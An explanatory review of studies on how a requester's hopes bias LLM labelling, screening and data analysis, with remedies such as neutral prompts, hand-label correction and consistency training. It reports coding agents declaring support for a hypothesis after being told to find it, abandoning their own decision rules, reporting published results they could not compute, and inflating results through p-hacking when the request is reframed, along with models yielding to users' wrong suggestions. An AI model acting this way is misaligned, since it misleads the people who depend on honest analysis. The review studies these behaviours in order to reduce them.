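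The order changed Claude Code's conclusions much more than its estimates. The share of runs that declared support for the hypothesis rose from 10% to 90%, whereas 8 of 72 human teams had concluded that the data supported it. The share of estimates that were significantly negative, as the hypothesis predicts, rose only from 18.7% to 26.0%, with overlapping uncertainty ranges. In signal detection terms, Claude Code lowered its threshold for calling the evidence support.

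Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the change mainly to missing decision rules. Under the neutral prompt, 11 of Claude Code's 20 plans included a rule, set in advance, for what would count as support, such as at least four of six results being negative and significant. Under the order, 8 plans included one. Of the 12 runs without a rule under the order, at least 10 ended in support, compared with 2 of 9 under the neutral prompt.

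This explanation covers only part of the shift. Since 18 runs ended in support, at least 6 of the 8 runs that stated a rule must have done so. None of the 11 runs with a rule ended in support under the neutral prompt. Writing a rule into the plan therefore gave little protection once the agent was ordered to find support. The order had more effect on whether the agent went back to the rule at the end. Ten conclusions quoted a rule under the neutral prompt, and only two did under the order. In another run, Claude Code openly chose a looser counting rule over the test its own plan required.

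Unlike a hint, the order changed the task by telling the agent to pick out favourable results, so some of the 18 supportive conclusions came from the agent simply following instructions. Someone who reads only the conclusion could not tell this, though. Codex received the same order and barely changed its verdicts, so it is hard to predict what another system would do.

Screening may be more easily swayed by a requester's hopes than this kind of analysis. The agents got their estimates by running code on fixed data, and once an agent has chosen the method, a regression returns the same number whatever the requester hopes for. A model that reads a grant description and answers "Yes" or "No" does no such calculation, so its whole task resembles the step at which Claude Code was swayed.

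### When the hoped-for answer is in the file

Telling an agent to match a known result can also lead it to report a result it never found. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026) had earlier versions of the two agents rerun published analyses in 221 tasks from 54 papers. Ten of the tasks lacked necessary data or code, so the correct answer was that nobody could reproduce the result. In some runs the agents received the published paper, and in others they received both the paper and a nudge to prefer the results closest to the published ones.

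| Correct answers on the ten impossible tasks | Data and code only | With the paper | With the paper and the nudge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 100% | 63% | 70% |
| Codex | 100% | 90% | 60% |

The researchers describe the nudge as lowering Claude Code's score from 100% to 70% and Codex's from 90% to 60%. But Claude Code's starting score comes from runs without the paper, while Codex's matches the runs with it. The nudged agents always had the paper, so the fair comparison for both is the middle column, which covers runs with the paper but no nudge. By that comparison, Codex got nine fewer answers right in 30 attempts when nudged, and Claude Code got two more right.

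Claude Code therefore scored lower without any pressure. When it could see the published numbers, it tended to report them instead of noticing that it couldn't calculate them. A screening prompt could create a similar problem by including last year's cut list or a colleague's provisional verdicts, even if nobody said they wanted the new verdicts to match.

For Codex, the nudge looks more like a looser threshold for reporting a result. It cut the share of all tasks on which Codex gave no answer from 12.2% to 0.5% and raised overall accuracy from 65.4% to 74.1%. The pressure made Codex persist, which led to more correct answers on solvable tasks but also more false results on impossible ones. Only ten of the 221 tasks were impossible, so the gain in overall accuracy hides the extra false results.

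### Orders that models refuse

An explicit order doesn't always have more effect than a hint. Samuel Asher and colleagues at Stanford tested this in 640 sessions with two coding agents (*Do Claude Code and Codex p-Hack?*, 2026). To p-hack is to try one analysis after another until something looks statistically significant. Under increasing pressure to find an effect, the agents analysed data from four published political science studies that had found little or none. According to a summary in Balani and Panda's *Reporting Under Pressure* (2026), when the researchers directly asked for significant results, the agents refused, calling it scientific misconduct, and their estimates stayed stable.

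The agents stopped refusing when the prompt presented the same search as a way of reporting uncertainty. They systematically tried alternative analyses and produced inflated results, and the inflation was greater where the study's design left more choices open. The words "analytically defensible" in the order that Claude Code obeyed may have had a similar effect, by making the request sound like good practice.

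This resembles Orne's suspicion that the most obvious demands are not the most effective, although the reason is probably different. His students would have gone against an obvious demand because they wanted to be honest, whereas the agents may have recognised a kind of request they were trained to refuse. A manager who writes "find what we can cut" is unlikely to trigger a refusal, because looking for savings is a respectable request.

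Balani and Panda tested how a model describes results that it doesn't have to calculate. They wrote four summaries of a made-up study: a real effect, an apparent effect with another explanation (a confound), clearly no effect, and a sample too small to tell. They paired each summary with each of four requests and gave the model each combination 30 times, for 480 responses. Another model compared each response with the correct interpretation. The table shows the percentage of responses whose main claim about the data was wrong.

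| Data | Neutral request | "Completely honest" | Find any sign of significance | Be brutally critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real effect | 0 | 0 | 3 | 97 |
| Confounded effect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Clear absence of effect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Sample too small to tell | 3 | 13 | 100 | 70 |

The responses behind the 100% figure mostly erred in the opposite direction from what the researcher hoped for. When asked to find significance in the small sample, the model usually declined to claim an effect, but it went too far and described the result as a credible sign of no effect when the data couldn't settle the question. Across all 480 responses, the judge found only five that presented a result more positively than the data justified.

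The instruction to criticise was far more effective than the instruction to praise. When told to criticise a real and consistent effect, the model cast doubt on it by citing the sample size or calling the results suspiciously uniform. Similarly, in the experiments that asked models to find problems, they reported faults in sound code. A requester who wants items rejected may therefore get more compliance than one who wants them approved, even when the two requests are equally forceful. Screening for waste or error requires this kind of critical reading.

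Tone changed more often than substance. When the data clearly showed no effect and the request was to find significance, the model reached the right conclusion every time, but the judge marked 90% of the responses as too positive or too negative in tone. Some other results are hard to interpret because the judge gave contradictory labels. It was supposed to mark a response as "tone only" when the main claim was essentially correct. But when the data showed a real effect and the request was for brutal criticism, it marked 97% of responses as factually wrong and 100% as "tone only", so 29 of the 30 responses received both labels.

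The percentages are also less general than they look. Each kind of data is represented by a single summary, so the zeros for the confounded effect may reflect how plainly that summary revealed the problem. Balani and Panda don't name the model they tested. Both strong requests were orders about what to look for. None of the four requests only mentioned how much a significant result would mean to the researcher, which would have been much closer to the manager's case.

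### Can hiding the purpose cause errors?

Psychologists deal with demand effects by blinding, which means keeping the hypothesis and the design of the experiment from participants. Gui and Toubia (2025), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, argue that blinding a model in the same way can backfire when researchers use it to simulate human subjects.

Researchers asked GPT-4o-mini whether a shopper would buy each of 40 grocery products at prices from zero to twice the normal price. Each prompt showed one price and didn't mention an experiment. When about 1,000 people answered similar questions, their willingness to buy fell as the price rose, as expected. The simulated shoppers' willingness rose at first and then fell, and this pattern held when the researchers left out the price of zero.

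The cause seems to be what the model assumes about everything the prompt leaves out. When Gui and Toubia asked it to fill in missing details, a higher price led it to imagine that competing products cost more, that the shopper had paid more last time, and that the product had longer until its expiry date. Those guesses are sensible, because such things do go together in real shops. But an experiment on price has to hold them constant. If u stands for the unstated circumstances, the experiment should measure

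Σ P(buy | price, u) × P(u)

with the same mix of circumstances at every price. A blinded prompt gives

Σ P(buy | price, u) × P(u | price)

in which the circumstances change along with the price.

A made-up example shows how this can reverse a result. Suppose a shopper would buy a fresh yoghurt 80% of the time at $1 and 60% at $2, and a yoghurt close to its expiry date 20% of the time at $1 and 10% at $2. If one yoghurt in ten is close to expiry at either price, the purchase rate falls from 74% to 55% as the price rises. But if the low price leads the model to treat half of the $1 yoghurts as close to expiry, its simulated shoppers buy 50% of the time at $1 and 55% at $2, so a higher price appears to increase demand.

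Adding details about the shoppers, such as their age and income, improved the simulation but didn't fully correct it. Gui and Toubia also point out that every detail in a prompt draws the model's attention. A model that has just read a rival product's price will probably take it into account, even though a real shopper may never think about it. They address this by telling the model how the experiment works, so that it doesn't read anything into the price. This improved the results for every model they tested.

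The argument applies only partly to labelling. A model labelling a tweet or a grant description has the full text to work from, so it has less to invent than when it simulates a shopper, who exists only in its response. The risk returns when the inclusion rule is vague. A model that has to interpret "can cut" without being told the purpose will guess one, and the guess may change from one item to the next. It might assume a budget crisis for an expensive contract and routine housekeeping for a cheap one. Orne thought that human subjects would similarly form some idea of the purpose from whatever cues they had, "no matter how meager".

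A prompt can explain a study's design without revealing which result the researcher wants. Gui and Toubia's remedy is to tell the model that an experiment is varying the price, which doesn't require saying that the researcher hopes demand will fall steeply. Their results are a reason to give a model the information it needs to interpret the task, but they don't show that also stating the hoped-for result would be harmless.

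## What can the person running a screen do?

The person running a screen can reword the prompt, change the form of the model's answers and check some verdicts by hand. Researchers have rarely tested these remedies on prompts that reveal what the requester wants, but two earlier results come close. In tests by Shapira and colleagues, telling Llama-3.1-8B not to be sycophantic made it far less responsive to stated wishes. In an experiment by Lynch and colleagues, a more precise rule sharply reduced Claude Mythos Preview's wrong labels, but mostly because the model stopped giving valid labels. The evidence for most other remedies comes from prompts with no stated goal, so we can only infer that they would reduce a tilt. Hand-labelling a random sample is an exception, because it measures the model's errors whatever caused them.

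### Before the run

The manager's original prompt was "find the items we can cut from this list". A version without the wish might read:

> Does this budget line pay for an unused service? A service is unused if its login records cover the past six months and show no logins. Answer "Yes" if the line pays for an unused service, "No" if it does not, and "Not enough information" if the records are missing or incomplete. Judge this line on its own. Any number of lines may qualify, including none. A wrong "Yes" is four times as serious as a wrong "No".

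The new prompt doesn't mention cuts or savings, and "unused" is a more neutral label than the VA's "munchable". The manager now has to decide what "can cut" means, which is most of the effort this remedy takes. To also include lines where a free tool would do the same job, the manager needs a second question with its own definition. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, models yielded to users far less often on established facts than on personal choices, which is the main reason to expect a precise rule to help.

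Clearer criteria don't guarantee a good screen, however. Huotala, Kuutila and Mäntylä (2026), in *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?*, rewrote the criteria of seven reviews that models had screened badly or inconsistently. They expanded abbreviations, split criteria that contained several conditions, replaced negative wording and took definitions of vague terms from the reviews themselves. They also removed criteria that nobody could check from a title and abstract. Eight recent models then missed an average of 89 of the 107 relevant papers, down from 95.

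One of the original criteria excluded papers that described prototypes without discussing method, and also papers not written in English. Huotala and colleagues present this criterion as clear evidence for splitting criteria, because the models agreed perfectly about language once it had its own criterion. But the models' agreement about prototypes was only 0.42, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.48 for the original combined criterion. Splitting the criterion did not make the harder judgment, about prototypes, any easier.

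Removing criteria that the model can't check seems more clearly useful. In its prompt, the VA asked the model whether in-house staff could do a contractor's work, but a contract doesn't show what the staff can do.

The prompt can still say what the screen is about. Huotala and colleagues report that in the earlier test of 515 prompts, models screened better when the prompt included the review's title. A title shows what the reviewers are studying but not how many papers they hope to find.

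"Not enough information" is meant for cases like the VA's ceiling-lift contract. The evidence for such an option is mixed. Huotala and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-5.1 both screened better when they had to exclude doubtful papers immediately than when they could label them unsure. The option also lengthens the list of possible cuts if the manager treats every "Not enough information" as one. Instead, someone should look for the missing records and keep those lines in the budget until that search is done.

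A quota sets the number of flags before anyone looks at the evidence. If only 50 lines in 1,000 are true members, a request for 200 forces even a perfect model to make 150 false alarms. Quotas for each batch have the same effect. The instruction "Pick the two weakest lines in each batch of 20" produces 100 flags, at least 50 of them wrong, and about 36% of random batches contain no true member.

### During the run

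The manager can ask the model for the probability that a line meets the rule, instead of a verdict, and set the cut-off afterwards. The sentence about a wrong "Yes" should then be removed from the prompt, because the cut-off (0.8 for those costs) already accounts for them. Other people can see and question the cut-off, and a single run shows how long the list would be at any value.

The model's numbers may not be accurate probabilities, so the manager should compare them with hand labels before choosing a cut-off. If lines that the model rates at 0.9 are unused only 80% of the time, a manager who wants an 80% chance that a line is unused should set the cut-off at 0.9. Choosing the cut-off this way would also offset a tilt that raised every estimate but left the lines in the same order. The comparison has to use the final prompt and scale, since Huotala and colleagues cite a study in which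 changing a rating scale from 1–5 to 1–10 significantly affected the results. Huotala and colleagues leave probability cut-offs to future work.

#### Asking in both directions

The manager can also use opposite questions as a routine check, asking the model in one conversation whether a line pays for an unused service and in another whether it pays for a service in use. If the answers are "Yes" then "No", the line goes on the list, and if they are "No" then "Yes", it stays off. A person reviews the line if the answers are any other combination.

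Suppose each question gets a wrong answer for 10% of the lines in the budget screen. If the errors were independent, the list would shrink from 140 lines to 50, about 40 of them correct, and a person would have to check another 180. In practice, the same lines would probably be difficult both times, so asking both questions would expose fewer errors. If both questions got exactly the same lines wrong, the list would stay at 140 and no lines would be checked.

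Two-way questioning could also miss a tilt toward the requester's goal. A model that leaned toward cuts would answer "yes" when asked whether a doubtful service is unused and "no" when asked whether it is in use. Those answers are consistent, so the line would go on the list. To detect this tilt, the manager would also have to reverse the stated goal, as in the crossed experiment described earlier.

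*DeFrame* automates a related method for reducing social bias. The model answers a question, rewrites it with the opposite framing, drafts a guideline for answering both versions consistently, and revises its first answer. This takes four calls to the model instead of one. On a benchmark of social stereotypes, the method reduced the difference in bias between positively and negatively worded questions by 92%, averaged over eight open models. But the correct answer to every question in that test was "Unknown", so a model that just became more reluctant to commit to an answer would also have scored well. In a screen, the same reluctance would produce many "Not enough information" judgments.

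The researchers also added the steps one at a time. For Llama 3.1 8B on questions about disability, the difference between the two wordings was 12.3 points with no remedy, 2.1 with a simple revision and 0.2 with the full procedure. On questions about gender, the simple revision increased the difference from 3.9 points to 5.1, and the full procedure reduced it only to 2.5. The prompts didn't reveal a requester's goal, so these results don't show whether the method would correct a tilt toward what a requester wants.

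#### Extracting facts before applying the rule

The person running a screen can also extract facts in one pass and apply the rule in another. Unlike the first prompt in the VA's tool, the first prompt here would contain nothing about what to cut, only a request for the date of the last login and the period covered by the records. An ordinary program could then apply the six-month rule and give the same result whatever the manager hoped for.

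Many rules can't be reduced to dates, and separating the criteria can make a screen worse when each one requires judgment. In October 2026, Huotala and colleagues reported testing eight models on 1,726 papers. In one version, the models judged each criterion and gave an overall verdict. In the other, they judged only the criteria, and a formula combined their answers. The formula typically included a paper only if it met every inclusion criterion and no exclusion criterion.

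With the formula, average precision fell from 0.64 to 0.62, and the hit rate (recall) fell from 0.41 to 0.38. The models missed about ten more of the roughly 360 relevant papers and, judging by these averages, flagged about as many irrelevant ones as before.

A strict formula can miss relevant papers because small errors add up. If a relevant paper has to pass five criteria, and the model judges each correctly 95% of the time, the paper gets through only 77% of the time (assuming independent errors). A model that gives its own overall verdict can disregard one doubtful criterion.

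The formula may not have caused all of the loss, because the researchers also changed the instructions. The results also varied by model. GPT-5.5's precision rose from 0.60 to 0.64 while its hit rate fell from 0.41 to 0.35, and Kimi K2.6 barely changed. Huotala and colleagues advise against the formula for literature reviews, where missed papers matter most. But none of their prompts revealed which result the requester hoped for, so the experiment measured the loss from separating the criteria, not whether separating them would prevent a tilt. If it did, a slightly lower hit rate might be acceptable on a cut list.

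The method should work best when the criteria concern simple facts. The models agreed almost perfectly on whether "the paper is a primary study" (0.97), but much less on whether papers "fully or partly focus" on a topic (0.26).

#### Leaving out earlier verdicts

The prompt should also leave out earlier verdicts, such as last year's cut list. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, had eight models score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. Some prompts included a note describing the text as a revision and giving an earlier score, which the researchers had chosen at random from below the pass mark of 4. The note lowered the average scores of seven models. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's average fell by 0.71 points, and the share of texts it passed fell by 22 percentage points. The effect on Llama 3.3 70B was only 0.03 points.

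The researchers tested two remedies on GPT-4.1: a warning to disregard earlier scores, and an instruction to analyse each criterion separately before giving a score. They tried both first on a single summary, then on 219 marketing messages that the model had to sort by whether they complied with certain rules. For the messages, the prompt either included a wrong earlier label or didn't.

| Remedy | Change in summary score due to the note | Accuracy on messages, no earlier label | Accuracy on messages, wrong earlier label |
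|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.43 | 76% | 68% |
| Warning to disregard | −0.46 | 74% | 74% |
| Separate analysis of criteria | −0.63 | 68% | 63% |

The warning worked on the messages but not on the summary, where the note still lowered the new score, although the size of the earlier score made almost no difference. The separate analysis increased the note's effect on the summary and reduced accuracy on the messages even without a wrong label. It also used 18% more tokens (the units of text that providers charge for), while the warning used 6% more. Leaving out the earlier label costs nothing, and accuracy on the messages was at least as high as with the warning.

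The prompt for a second pass should also leave out the first verdict. Kapetanovic and colleagues had GPT-4.1 re-examine 222 messages that an older model had misclassified. GPT-4.1 corrected 22% of them when the prompt left out the older model's label, but only 11% when the prompt included it.

These experiments tested anchoring on an earlier judgment, not responding to a requester's wish. An earlier judgment normally contains some evidence about an item, though these didn't, so a model has more reason to use one than to use a wish. A warning might therefore work better against a wish, as it did for Llama-3.1-8B, but nobody has shown this for a screen.

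### After the run

A random sample of hand-labelled lines shows how far off the model's count is. The sample needs to include both lines the model flagged and lines it didn't, because checking only one group reveals only one kind of error. The VA's prompt revisions had this weakness.

Suppose the manager checks 50 of the 140 flagged lines and 100 of the other 860. Of the 50 flagged lines, 16 (32%) are really unused services, so the full list of 140 should contain about 45. One of the 100 unflagged lines is also an unused service, which suggests the model missed about 9 in total. The corrected estimate is therefore about 53 unused services, far fewer than the 140 the model flagged.

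The estimate of misses is very rough. Even if none of the 100 unflagged lines had been a true member, there could still be 24 among the 860, because a sample of 100 would include none of those 24 about one time in twenty. Finding misses takes far more checking when true members are rare.

#### Correcting totals and comparisons

Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, extend this arithmetic to comparisons between groups and other statistical analyses. They call their method design-based supervised learning. In its simplest form, it leaves the model's label (1 for a flag, 0 otherwise) unchanged for every unchecked item and replaces it for every checked item with

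model's label + (hand label − model's label) / probability of checking the item

In the budget example, a flagged line had a 50 in 140 chance of a check, so a wrong flag becomes 1 − 140/50, or −1.8. A missed line had a 100 in 860 chance and becomes 8.6. The sample contained 34 wrong flags and one miss, so the corrected total is

140 − (34 × 2.8) + 8.6 = 53.4

This is the same estimate as before. A label of −1.8 has no meaning for an individual line, because each error in the sample also represents similar errors that nobody checked. The method corrects the total, but wrongly flagged lines that nobody checked stay on the manager's list.

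It can also remove a false difference between groups. In the earlier example, the model flagged 220 of 1,000 Labour speeches and 260 of 1,000 Conservative ones as economic, although the true number was 200 for both. If a researcher labels 200 random speeches from each party, the expected errors are 8 wrong flags and 4 misses for Labour, and 16 wrong flags and 4 misses for the Conservatives. Each error in the sample represents five in the full set, so subtracting the wrong flags and adding the misses gives 220 − 40 + 20 = 200 for Labour and 260 − 80 + 20 = 200 for the Conservatives.

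The researcher could ignore the model and use only the hand labels, which would also be right on average. But they would need about 400 hand-labelled Labour speeches and 290 Conservative ones to match the precision of the combined estimate. Using the model saves more labelling for Labour because it made fewer errors on those speeches.

In the full method, a statistical model first predicts each hand label from the language model's label and other information about the item. It learns from hand labels in other parts of the data, so an item's own hand label never influences its prediction. The researcher has to know each item's chance of being selected for hand labeling, and that chance must be above zero for every item. The method makes no assumption about why the language model errs, so it can correct for a tilt even if no one knows the cause.

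The correction is necessary even when labels are highly accurate. In a simulation by Egami and colleagues, labels that were 90% accurate produced 95% confidence intervals that contained the true value only 40% of the time. *Can Large Language Models Transform Computational Social Science?* (2023) reports that with 25 hand labels, the corrected intervals contained the true value more than 86% of the time on each of 17 tasks. For a rare category, 25 would be too few, because at a base rate of 5%, a random sample of 25 contains no members of the category 28% of the time.

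Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues published in *Science* in 2023, uses a similar correction. In its simplest form, it averages the model's labels over all items and adds the average difference between hand labels and model labels in the sample. For the Labour speeches, this gives 22% + (4 − 8)/200 = 20%.

These corrections depend on good hand labels, and people don't always agree on them. *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (2026) extends the approach to human labels that contain errors. A reviewer who shares the manager's hopes could also tilt the sample, and seeing the model's verdicts could anchor the reviewer's judgment, so whoever labels the sample should see neither the goal nor the verdicts. Kapetanovic and colleagues describe a classic anchoring experiment in which people watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number, then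 estimated what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. They estimated 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65.

#### Testing whether a model can replace a person

In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) propose a test of whether a model can replace a human labeller. At least three people label the same 50 to 100 random items. The researcher sets one person aside and checks, for each item, whether that person or the model agrees with more of the others, counting ties for both.

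The researcher then uses a statistical test to check whether the model does at least as well as the person, with an allowance for the higher cost of human labels. The recommended allowance is 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained workers and 0.1 for casual online workers. They repeat the test for each person and adjust for the number of tests. The model passes if it succeeds against at least half of the people. On nine of ten datasets, at least one of the six models passed with some form of prompt.

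The test measures how often a model disagrees with the experts, but not in which direction. Suppose three experts label 100 budget lines and all agree that exactly five are true members. A model that flags those five and ten others disagrees with the experts on 10% of the lines. That is far enough below the 20% allowance for the model to pass, even though two-thirds of the lines it flagged are wrong. A model with five misses and five false alarms would get the same result. A model that flags nothing would pass even more easily, with 5% disagreement.

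A similar problem appeared in one of the ten datasets, where people rated summaries from 1 to 5 and gave the top score for factual consistency 89% of the time. Mistral-7B gave similarly lopsided ratings and did much better on this measure than the other models, although its scores across the whole dataset correlated at only 0.12 with people's.

Calderon and colleagues suggest an adjustment that gives rare labels more weight, which should expose a model that flags nothing. But it could make over-inclusion harder to detect. If members and non-members counted equally as groups, ten false alarms among 95 non-members would count as an error of about 5% instead of 10%. Careless labellers can also make the test easier to pass, so the researchers recommend reporting how closely the labellers agreed.

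A pass applies only to the prompt that the researcher tested. If someone later adds "We have to find savings this quarter" to it, the manager can rerun the hand-labelled lines and compare the hit and false-alarm rates under the two prompts.

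## Can training remove the tilt and keep useful responsiveness?

The manager's remedies leave the model unchanged, but a developer could train it to give the same verdict whether or not the prompt shows that the requester hopes for cuts. In the closest experiments, researchers trained models to ignore a user's opinion about a multiple-choice question, so the results apply to screening only by analogy.

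### Where sycophancy arises

Developers usually build an assistant by first training a network to predict text (pre-training), then training it on example requests with good responses (supervised fine-tuning), and then training it to favour the responses that raters prefer (preference training). Researchers have often blamed preference training for sycophancy, partly because Sharma and colleagues found that raters somewhat favoured responses that matched a user's views.

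In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) checked this explanation on three families of small models whose developers released a copy after each training stage. The pushback test measured how often a model gave up a right answer when a user objected. The opinion test measured how often it sided with the user on two-option questions, where 50% would be neutral. The advice test measured several habits together, such as flattering the user and accepting a doubtful premise. Higher percentages mean more sycophancy.

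| Test and model | Pre-training | Fine-tuning | Preference training | Release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushback, SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| Pushback, OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| Pushback, Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Opinion, SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Opinion, OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Opinion, Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
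| Advice, SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| Advice, OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| Advice, Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points, but the average change across all nine was only 0.3 points. The largest late increase was 11.7 points, on opinions for OLMo 3. It came after preference training, when the developers rewarded the model for answers that a program could check.

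Human ratings may still matter indirectly, because larger models that had themselves been through preference training wrote a sizable part of the fine-tuning data. In all three families, the responses that raters preferred scored higher than the rejected ones on an internal measure of sycophancy. This agrees with Sharma and colleagues about the ratings. However, the models were trained on 7 to 43 times as many fine-tuning examples as preference examples.

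The newer study's pushback results look quite different from those of Yao and colleagues, whose base models (fresh from pre-training) mostly kept their answers when a user wrote only that they didn't think the answer was right. The objections in the newer study escalated to justifications and citations, which may explain much of the difference. A hopeful screening prompt is more like a claim in the prompt than an objection to an answer, and every base model Yao and colleagues tested already deferred to such claims. If a requester's hopes work the same way, collecting better ratings would not remove the tilt.

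Yao and colleagues also separated how far a suggestion moved a model from how firmly the model had held its answer, measuring both in log-odds (the natural logarithm of the odds). Within each model, a suggestion moved the log-odds by a broadly similar amount whether the model was sure or unsure, so its answer changed mainly where it had been unsure. For example, adding 1 to the log-odds of "Yes" would raise its probability from 40% to 64%, which changes the verdict, but from 5% to only about 13%.

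Pushing every item equally has the same effect as shifting the threshold, c. With the bell curves from the first section, adding 1 to the log-odds lowers c by 1/d′, or 0.39 in the budget screen. The false-alarm rate would rise from 10% to about 19%, and the list would grow from 140 lines to about 225. Post-training made the models' typical lead for their own answer two to twenty times as large, so the released models changed fewer answers, though they may have given the suggestion just as much weight. A larger lead also makes wrong answers harder to correct.

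The suggestions included a wish ("I'm really hoping the answer is", followed by an option). No suggestion moved any model away from the suggested option. But just mentioning an option, without endorsing it, had at least half the effect of a professor's endorsement, so some of the influence of a wish for "cuts" might come from the word itself.

### Where a user's view overrides the answer

In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) looked for the layer of a network at which a user's opinion overrides the model's own answer. Layers process text in sequence, and the researchers used a technique called the logit lens to see which answer the model would give if it stopped at a particular layer. They gave seven models questions with and without a sentence such as "I believe the right answer is B". The user's suggested answer was always wrong, and the models agreed with it in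 63.7% of cases on average.

In Llama 3.1 8B, neither the right answer nor the user's answer had a clear lead in the first ten layers. When the prompt didn't include the user's opinion, a preference for the right answer emerged between about layers 16 and 19. When it did, that preference never became strong, and the user's answer took the lead around layer 19. These measurements suggest that the opinion stops the right answer from gaining a lead, although Wang and colleagues describe the effect as overriding what the model has learned.

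They then copied the internal state from the plain prompt into the run with the user's opinion, which reduced Llama's sycophancy by 36%. The reverse swap made the model sycophantic on plain prompts. However, they swapped the states at layer 32, the model's last, where the answer is nearly complete. The result shows that the late state carries the user's influence, which is almost certain anyway, but not that the influence starts there.

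### Training a model to ignore a cue

Consistency training tries to remove that influence using the model's own answers. In the version that Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, tested against sycophancy, the steps are as follows:

1. Take a plain question, such as "What is 2 + 2?" with two options.
2. Make a second prompt by adding a cue, such as "I like answer A, but what do you think?", where A is wrong.
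3. Record the model's answer to the plain question.
4. Train the model to give that same answer to the prompt with the cue.

A second version trains the internal states instead of the answer. It minimises the average of

‖h(prompt with cue) − h₀(plain prompt)‖²

where h is the internal state of the model in training and h₀ is that of the original model. The average covers every layer, and every position in the stretch of text that follows the cue and is identical in both prompts.

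The cue in step 2 expresses a liking for an answer, so it is fairly close to a wish. Both versions of the training reduced sycophancy in four Gemma models and in Gemini 2.5 Flash, and neither damaged general knowledge, as measured by ordinary exam questions. The smallest Gemma model avoided the user's wrong suggestion on 49% of questions before training and 64% after the second version. Irpan and colleagues warn that such models might learn to ignore too much. Their sycophancy test could not detect this because it contained only wrong suggestions, so a model that ignored every suggestion would have earned a perfect score.

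Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, applied four kinds of consistency training to two small models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, and then gave them both right and wrong suggestions. All four reduced the influence of the suggestions used in training. But on questions that the models got wrong unaided, right suggestions lost about as much influence as wrong ones. The difference between the two losses ranged from −2 to +7 percentage points, where a positive figure means that right suggestions lost more.

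The training data made this outcome more likely. The suggestion was wrong in 974 of the 1,213 questions, and the target was always the model's own unaided answer. Even when the suggestion was right, Gemma's target differed from it in 144 of 239 cases, so the training often taught the model to reject correct suggestions. Gupta, Zhang and Jin also tried targets that depended on whether the suggestion was right. Models trained on these targets stayed more responsive to right suggestions but resisted wrong ones less.

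Equal losses are not a defect for wishes, because a wish is not evidence even when it happens to match the truth. The more important question for screening is whether training against wishes would also weaken a model's response to stated costs, base rates or definitions. None of the experiments in this group included such information.

The protection also depended heavily on where the suggestion appeared. The methods mostly worked well when it came before the question, as it always did in training. When it came at the end of the prompt, two of the four methods removed less than a tenth of the tendency to follow wrong suggestions. A requester who mentions the savings target again after the budget line might therefore undo much of the benefit. Protection was also weaker against other kinds of cue, and one method barely changed how often Llama followed them.

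A trained habit can easily pass for resistance. After one kind of training, Gemma answered D to 54% of questions that contained no suggestion, and a model that usually answers D will seem to resist suggestions of A, B or C. A screening model that learned to answer "No" would also seem to resist a wish for cuts. Gupta, Zhang and Jin also trained Gemma on its own answers to prompts without suggestions, and this achieved two-thirds of the reduction from one of the methods. An experiment on screening would need the same control to measure how much of any improvement came from learning to ignore the wish.

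Consistency training also depends on the model giving a good answer to the plain prompt. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) started with models that were already sycophantic. One training set had arithmetic problems where the user's answer was always right and the model confirmed it, and the model learned to confirm wrong answers as well. According to Gupta, Zhang and Jin, consistency training made such models more sycophantic. If the plain prompt for a screen were "find the items we can cut", the training could preserve any tilt that wording already causes.

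### Adjusting the network during a run

Researchers can also change a model's internal state while it answers, without retraining it. Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) did this in *Framing Matters* to make decisions less sensitive to framing. They rewrote dilemmas from medicine, law and everyday ethics, changing the emphasis but not the facts. One version might stress immediate consequences and another distant ones.

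Their method, VALIGN, has three parts. A standing instruction tells the model to step back from the urgency and emotional pull of the presentation and rely on its core values. VALIGN then shifts the model's internal state towards the state it was in when it described those values. Finally, it removes the four directions in which urgent or vivid wording moves the state most. The table shows the percentage of decisions that changed. The rewording column is a simple average of the published figures for the three kinds of framing.

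| Model | Neutral rewording | New framing | New framing, told to be objective | New framing, VALIGN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.9 | 28.6 | 50.7 | 13.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 16.2 | 21.9 | 52.3 | 18.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 18.4 | 32.3 | 53.1 | 21.1 |

VALIGN reduced the effect of framing to roughly that of neutral rewording before VALIGN, so much of the original framing effect was instability under any change of wording. The instruction to be objective appears to have backfired badly, but random answers to a two-option choice would change about half the time. The instruction may therefore have disrupted the models' decisions altogether, without making the framing more persuasive.

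None of the framings stated what a requester wanted. VALIGN could also remove too much, since urgency should sometimes affect a decision, especially when choosing which patient to treat. Erasing the model's internal response to urgent wording might weaken its response to real urgency, and counting changed decisions would not reveal the loss.

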